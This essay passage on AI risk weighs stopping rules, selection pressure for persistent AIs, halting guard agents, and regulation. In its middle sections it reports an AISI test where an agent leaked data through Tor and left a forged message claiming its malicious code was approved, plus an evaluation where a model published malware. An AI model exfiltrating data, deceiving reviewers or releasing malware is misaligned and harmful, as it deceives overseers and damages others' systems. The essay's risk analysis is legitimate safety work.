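Customers often pay for agents that keep going. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares a passive AI to a screwdriver, which stops turning screws when its owner puts it down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI this passive would be less useful, because hard tasks such as developing medical cures take initiative and perseverance. They report that some models acted "a bit lazy" and that AI companies retrained them to push harder, but they don't name the models.

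This doesn't show that the companies removed a working stopping rule. A model that leaves a program half finished has stopped too early, and training it to finish doesn't necessarily teach it to keep checking afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares think the two are hard to separate, especially on long, complicated tasks.

Competition could spread persistent designs even if most developers preferred restrained ones. Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they meet three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

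- Variation: systems differ from one another.
- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some kinds of system spread faster than others.

AI systems don't have to reproduce like animals for this to happen. Developers copy successful designs, reuse data and training methods, and imitate their competitors' products. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to justify the conditions, describes how a trait spreads. If new systems inherit the trait unchanged, it reduces to

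change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for a system without the stopping rule and 0 for one with it, w is the number of successors a system has, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if systems without the rule tend to have more successors. The table starts with 1% of systems lacking the rule and shows how that share changes if those systems have 20% more successors than the others, or 5% fewer.

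| Generation | 20% more successors | 5% fewer successors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 25 | 49% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.08% |

Selection therefore favors systems without the rule only if leaving it out gives them an advantage. Hendrycks expects it to, partly because an AI that is deeply involved in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off and so more likely to remain in use. Companies may also replace specific requests, such as making a layout more efficient, with open-ended ones, such as finding new ways to make money. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that competition pushes people to reduce their oversight of AIs, but its discussion of selection draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and isn't independent support for it.

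As evidence of the trend, Hendrycks describes the move from Deep Blue, a chess computer whose rules people could inspect, to AlphaZero, which taught itself and plays several games but is much harder to understand. The example shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that they gave up limits on how long a system runs. Customers who pay for computing by the minute have a reason to prefer agents that stop, and companies that sell agent software already recommend budgets. Hendrycks accepts that some economic incentives favor safety but thinks the demand for performance outweighs them.

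He also uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behavior that helps an AI spread at people's expense, including automating a job without intending harm. A program that does a bookkeeper's work and halts every evening is selfish in this sense. So even if selection favors selfish AIs, they might still stop when they finish their tasks.

### Can safe systems contain an unsafe one?

The third premise fails if people or other AIs stop an unsafe optimizer before it does severe harm. Suppose defenders stop 90% of the failures among the 100 independent systems. The chance that at least one gets through falls from 63% to about 10%. If they stop 99%, it falls to 1%. But if these are yearly figures and nothing changes, stopping 99% still leaves about a 10% chance that at least one gets through over ten years.

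Defense only narrowly worked in AISI's test. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behavior had begun three days earlier. Red Sky Alliance adds that the maintainer had a chance to catch the malicious code only because GitHub holds automatic checks on a newcomer's contribution until a maintainer approves them. In a separate Anthropic evaluation, a Mythos 5 run published malware that ran on 15 real systems within an hour.

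The Pointers Gone Wild blog post *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* describes a case in which nine laboratories build safe systems and a tenth does not. People might assume from the safe systems around them that the safety problem was solved. A superhuman AI could hide its intentions and carry out plans that took decades. The post concludes that the only defense against such an AI might be other, safe AIs.

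Nine safe systems have an advantage if they are about as capable as the unsafe one and together have more resources. They can compare observations, and a failed attack can warn everyone before a more capable attacker appears. AISI, for example, responded to its incident by tightening internet access and adding live monitoring to its tests. But the defenders have to notice the attack, and attackers may need to find only one weakness. A flaw shared with the unsafe system would also weaken the defense, because the safe systems could make the same mistake.

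### Guards that halt

Guarding a network is an ongoing task, unlike making ten paperclips. An agent that inspects the network once, finds no intruder and halts won't protect it from an intruder who arrives the next morning.

An ordinary program could start a new agent every hour to inspect the network and then halt. If an attack lasts 20 minutes and leaves no trace, an hourly inspection that takes only a moment has a one-in-three chance of catching it. Agents working in overlapping shifts would leave no gaps. Each agent would still have a finite task, and the program that starts them would need no goals of its own.

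In this arrangement, a guard cares only about its own shift, so it gains nothing from the next one. A single agent with the job of protecting the network forever would have a reason to stay running and to acquire more resources, like the agent with yearly orders for paperclips.

Short shifts make it harder to recognize an attack that takes months, because each guard sees only a small part of it. The guards could leave notes for one another, but an attacker might forge them. In AISI's test, an agent left a fake message for the next AI that might read it, claiming that somebody had already approved its malicious code. Guards would need records that attackers can't alter, and people would need to look for patterns across many shifts.

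Halting agents can therefore provide lasting defense if people keep running them on schedule and respond to what they find. They are less suited to finding and disabling every unsafe optimizer in the world, because that goal has no clear end and an agent pursuing it would need wide access and a lot of power. Giving an AI this goal would bring back the kind of optimizer that the stopping rule was meant to prevent.

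### Rules for every developer

A law can address the first premise by requiring every developer to build in limits. Suppose 95 of the 100 developers comply and reduce their risk to 0.01% each, while the other five stay at 1%. The chance of at least one failure falls from 63% to about 6%. A law could also keep companies that add limits from losing customers to rivals without them. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, but says it would have to be unprecedented.

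A legal rule would have to require something inspectors can check, such as a limit on running time, a record of what an agent has done or a working off switch. Inspectors couldn't easily confirm that a trained model has a goal that ends, since even its developers can't be sure of this. The law would therefore limit an agent's effort and access more reliably than its goals.

AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters have been common in tests of advanced models. A shared testing standard could also reduce the risk from these practices at every organization that followed it.

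Laws work only where governments enforce them. Pointers Gone Wild describes a fictional scenario in which Russia sees the United States and China build safe systems and rushes to build its own, using stolen technology and smuggled chips. Its scientists wrongly believe the system is safe and gradually let it run more of the government. Foreign inspectors can't enter the country, and its nuclear weapons make outside intervention dangerous. The scenario shows why a law that binds most developers may not bind the one that builds an unsafe system. The protection such a law gives depends partly on whether other countries can keep the necessary chips and models from that developer.

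### What one developer gains

If any system's failure would cause the same irreversible catastrophe, a developer's stopping rule makes a difference only when no other system fails. If 99 other systems each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that none of them fails is about 37%. Removing the developer's own 1% risk therefore lowers the total risk of catastrophe by only about 0.37 percentage points, from 63.4% to 63.0%.

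Most harms, though, matter regardless of what other systems do. If an agent floods a workshop or attacks a software project, its victims suffer whether or not another agent does the same elsewhere, so preventing those harms is worth just as much when other systems fail. A developer that runs 40 of the 100 systems also has far more influence on the total than a developer that runs one.

Even when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the rule becomes more valuable as others adopt it. If the other 99 systems each have a 0.01% chance of failing and the developer's own has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 2%. Making the developer's system safe cuts that roughly in half.
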